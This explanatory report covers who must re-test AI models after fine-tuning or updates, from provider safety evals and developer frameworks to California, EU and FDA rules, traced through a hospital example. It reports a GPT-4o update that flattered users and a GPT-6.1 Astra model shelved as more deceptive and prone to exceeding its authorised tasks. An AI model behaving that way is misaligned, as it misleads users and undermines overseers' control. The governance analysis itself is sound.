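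## What do developers and laws require when a model is modified?

Few rules require retesting a model just because someone has changed its weights. Fine-tuning services check customers' models for certain kinds of harmful content, and the largest developers promise to reassess their own models when capabilities rise. Legal duties depend mostly on how much computing power went into a model or what people use it for.

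A hospital might download an open model with eight billion weights that a software company has already edited to correct the maximum dose of a drug. If the hospital then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 patient notes, the training may undo the edit or weaken the model's refusals. Who has to check whether either has happened?

### What fine-tuning services test

If the hospital fine-tuned a hosted model instead, the provider might do some of the checking. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test that OpenAI runs after every fine-tuning job. It covers 13 categories of harmful output, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If the model misses the preset pass threshold for any category, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which category failed.

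Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks in its Azure service. Before training, the service scans the customer's data and rejects the job if the data contains too much harmful content. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model, using the same approach as for the original models. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

Amazon's documentation is less specific. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions automated tests that can fail a fine-tuning job if the model's answers conflict with the original model provider's licence terms or policies.

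| Service | What the provider tests after fine-tuning | What stops the model | What the customer must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 categories of harmful output | Too many failures in any one category | Test the model for its intended use |
| Azure | Violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm | Harmful output above a fixed rate | Test performance and robustness, then monitor and audit the answers |
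| Amazon Bedrock | Consistency with the model supplier's terms | Answers that conflict with those terms | Comply with the terms and answer for the content |

These checks are useful against a model that has become openly abusive, but they would probably miss the hospital's problem, because a wrong drug dose doesn't clearly fit any of OpenAI's or Azure's categories. A pass also doesn't show how much safety a model has lost, because the providers compare the modified model with a threshold, not with the original model. Azure keeps only a verdict of "deployable" or "not deployable".

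The tests can change, too. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same settings and random seed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A customer who keeps only the old passing result can't tell whether the model or the test has changed.

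Google leaves more to the customer. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation after training, and the customer chooses what it measures. The example code measures fluency. Google's general guidance makes customers responsible for following its usage policies.

OpenAI's check will soon matter less because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down eight days later. OpenAI recommends replacing them with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, and advises customers to send representative requests to both models before switching. OpenAI's tool for running such evaluations was due to close on 30 November 2026.

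Those customers will next lose the model they tested. They received three months' notice, although OpenAI's general policy promises at least six for most models. Customers new to Azure fine-tuning cannot move their GPT-4o work there, because Microsoft's deadline for them to sign up was 31 March 2026. Customers who joined in time could retrain a model on Azure, but it would have to pass Azure's test, which covers different categories, so a model that passed at OpenAI could still fail.

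### When developers re-test their own models

Hosted models also change when their developers update them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets out when they assess a model for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A gain in capability usually triggers an assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include new frontier models, minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights. OpenAI may therefore need a new assessment before it opens a model to fine-tuning, but not each time a customer fine-tunes it.

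In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also said it was adding alignment safeguards earlier in development and monitoring models more closely throughout.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on Risk Reports instead. When Anthropic (2026) introduced these in February, it planned to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic also has to address the risks of a new release that is significantly more capable than earlier models.

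In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with an intention to test the most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews from public launches to some large internal deployments.

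A fourfold increase in compute is a poor measure of risk if a few weeks of fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill, which is a good reason to drop the numbers. But dropping them makes the rule harder for outsiders to check, because they could verify whether compute had quadrupled, while only the company can decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

Capability triggers are also poorly suited to catching lost safeguards. Suppose an update halves a model's refusals but leaves its knowledge of biology unchanged. The safeguards that justified the earlier release are now weaker, but no capability has increased to trigger a reassessment. A careful developer would reassess the model anyway. These frameworks give little guidance on less catastrophic failures, such as bias or a lost factual edit.

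### Two updates at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This is another way that a model can unintentionally lose a safeguard through training.

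OpenAI had tested the model before release. It did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI later promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score.

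Alignment tests did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

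OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, so a rule requiring tests after every update would not have stopped its release. The company needed to test for flattery and to act on what its expert testers had noticed. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it measured the relevant behaviour and accepted a delay because of the result.

We shouldn't infer too much from the second case. GPT-6.1 Astra was a major release that would have attracted close attention, while the GPT-4o update was one of several routine ones. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision in both cases.

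### California makes some promises binding

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks have influenced the law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is the clearest example. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a model is a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

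Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

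This gives developers plenty of discretion. They can write a vague trigger, or revise their framework and publish their reasons. But a company that writes down a clear trigger and then ignores it now breaks the law, whereas before 2026 such commitments were not legally binding.

OpenAI now covers these duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and to some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight. The document uses parts of OpenAI's older framework to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. The older framework remains the basis for OpenAI's internal practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires.

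California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report on GPT-4o's flattery, even if it had been in force. The law defines catastrophic risks as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not apply to the hospital either, because training a model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the law's threshold.

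The answer is less certain if the hospital starts from a much larger open model. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning. If someone else's training already exceeded 10²⁶ operations, a literal reading might make the hospital a frontier developer after a day of fine-tuning. Legislators probably did not intend this.

### What publishers of open models document

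A hospital that uses an open model depends heavily on earlier developers' documentation. Han and Takahashi, whose weight patch strengthens refusals, also surveyed the documentation of public models. They used a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to collect models derived from four base models with one to two billion weights. They used a keyword filter to select pages that mentioned fine-tuning or safety terms, then used a language model to judge whether each page documented anything related to safety.

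| Base model | Derived models found | Kept by the filter | With a safety note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1,253 | 521 | 60 |
| Qwen3 | 562 | 388 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 549 | 159 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 | 324 | 230 | 36 |
| Total | 2,688 | 1,298 | 147 |

Only 11% of the filtered pages had a safety note, while 82% described the task and 28% named the training data. If none of the excluded pages had a safety note, the share among all 2,688 models would be about 5%. The true share could be a little higher, because the filter may have missed some notes, for example in other languages.

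Pages for larger models were not much more likely to have a safety note. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the size in the hospital example, 324 of 2,322 filtered pages (14%) had one.

Even these figures overstate how many developers tested for safety. The question covered safety-related "intent or measures", so a note could count even if it reported that someone had deliberately removed the model's refusals. Han and Takahashi's list of study models marks one such model as having a safety note. The judge, a small language model, may also have misread some pages.

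A safety note is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Of the seven fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models tested, the one whose safety declined most had a content-safety dataset listed in its training documentation, while the one whose safety improved most had no safety note. The hospital therefore can't rely on its model's page to judge safety, whether or not the page mentions it.

### The EU's one-third rule

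The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built with them. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document the model and its testing, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce the risks.

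When does someone who modifies a model take on these duties? The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that it happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, they use a compute threshold:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For the hospital's base model, that is

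6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

The threshold is one third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If each of the hospital's 10,000 notes has 1,000 tokens and training makes three passes, D is 30 million and the fine-tuning takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The hospital would have to do about 167,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

If the hospital can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, still about 23,000 times the hospital's total. The company that edited the drug dose is even further below the threshold, since an edit takes very little computation.

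Compute is a weak proxy for lost safeguards, because fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can undo most of a model's refusals. But the one-third rule is meant to determine who must document a model as its provider. Without a limit of this kind, thousands of people who publish small fine-tuned models would have to do the paperwork of a model developer. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission calls the threshold indicative.

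A modifier that crossed the threshold would not necessarily have to run a safety test either. The modifier's duties are limited to the modification, and for a model without systemic risk they consist mainly of documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk must carry out the model evaluations that the Act prescribes.

The same approach means that nobody has to send the hospital a list of edits, and without one it can't know which facts to test. The Act exempts many free and open models from the duty to give technical documentation to those who build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. The company that made the dose edit is probably not a provider.

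*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the wider criticism of compute thresholds, including that a developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model to gain advanced capabilities while staying below the limit. It also cites researchers who think governments should start with voluntary guidance for downstream developers and duties for the original ones, before regulating downstream developers directly. That would spare the hospital some work, but the original developer can't test a fine-tuned model it has never seen.

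The largest developers face stricter expectations when they change their own models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer that has signed up must update its risk report if a change undermines the reasons for considering the model safe enough. The code gives further training as an example. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. This is the closest any rule for general-purpose models comes to requiring re-verification, but it applies only to models with systemic risk.

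### High-risk uses

The hospital's duties in the EU depend much more on how it uses the model. Under the Act, whoever puts a high-risk system into service under its own name must first test it against suitable measures. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

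| What the hospital's system does | Likely class | Must the hospital test it under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises notes for administrative staff | Not high-risk | No specific duty |
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk listed use | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Recommends drug doses, and other hospitals can buy it | High-risk medical device, if it needs outside assessment | Yes, from August 2028; medical-device law already applies |

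EU medical-device law exempts health institutions from many requirements for devices they make and use themselves, if they meet certain conditions. The AI Act's high-risk product category covers devices that need an outside assessment, so a dosing tool that a hospital makes only for its own patients might avoid both that assessment and the high-risk class. The hospital would still have to show that the tool meets basic safety and performance requirements.

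Once a high-risk system is in use, the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For most listed uses, including triage, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its triage model again each month. If its first assessment described these updates and set limits on the results, an update within that plan is not a substantial modification. If the hospital never planned for updates, it has to work out whether the new training affected accuracy or robustness. In practice, that requires testing the updated model, even if no new assessment turns out to be necessary.

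A system already in use when the high-risk duties begin generally must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. A private hospital might therefore leave an old model unchanged to avoid the new duties, even if fine-tuning would make it safer.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. Normally, the device's maker needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for software that the maker retrains every month. Since a 2022 change in the law, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA can approve both together.

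The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), calls for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the maker to test each one
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

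For example, a company might plan to retrain software that detects strokes in brain scans. Its protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of scans, and to score no more than two points below the old version at any hospital. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another FDA review. If it fails, the company keeps the old version in service. A change outside the plan goes through the FDA's normal process.

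Under the plan, the company must therefore repeat the test each time but doesn't need new approval. It must also choose its pass marks before seeing the results, which makes a bad score harder to explain away. OpenAI had not committed to a pass mark for flattery when its testers raised doubts about GPT-4o.

This works best when the software has a narrow purpose and a measurable right answer. A company could set pass marks for a general medical chatbot on known cases, but it could hardly list every request the chatbot should refuse.

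In the US, the rules for the hospital itself also depend on how the software is used. Software that helps clinicians make decisions can fall outside the FDA's device rules if, among other conditions, the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. A chatbot that recommends doses directly to patients would not qualify. The device rules are aimed mainly at companies that market devices, so it is less clear how they apply to a tool that a hospital builds for its own staff. If the hospital fine-tunes an approved product it has bought, the manufacturer's change plan does not cover that change.

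In both the EU and the US, the hospital may have no specific legal duty to re-test a model that only summarises notes, but may have a clear one if it markets a device that recommends doses. Responsibility can be uncertain between those cases, but no one else is likely to test the exact weights the hospital uses, because the original developer never sees them and the company that edited the dose tested an earlier version.

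The hospital could follow the FDA's method voluntarily. Before its first update, it could state in writing that the old version will stay in service unless the updated model gives the correct maximum dose for each of 20 wordings of the question and refuses a set share of harmful requests. It would first have to ask the software company which facts the company had edited.
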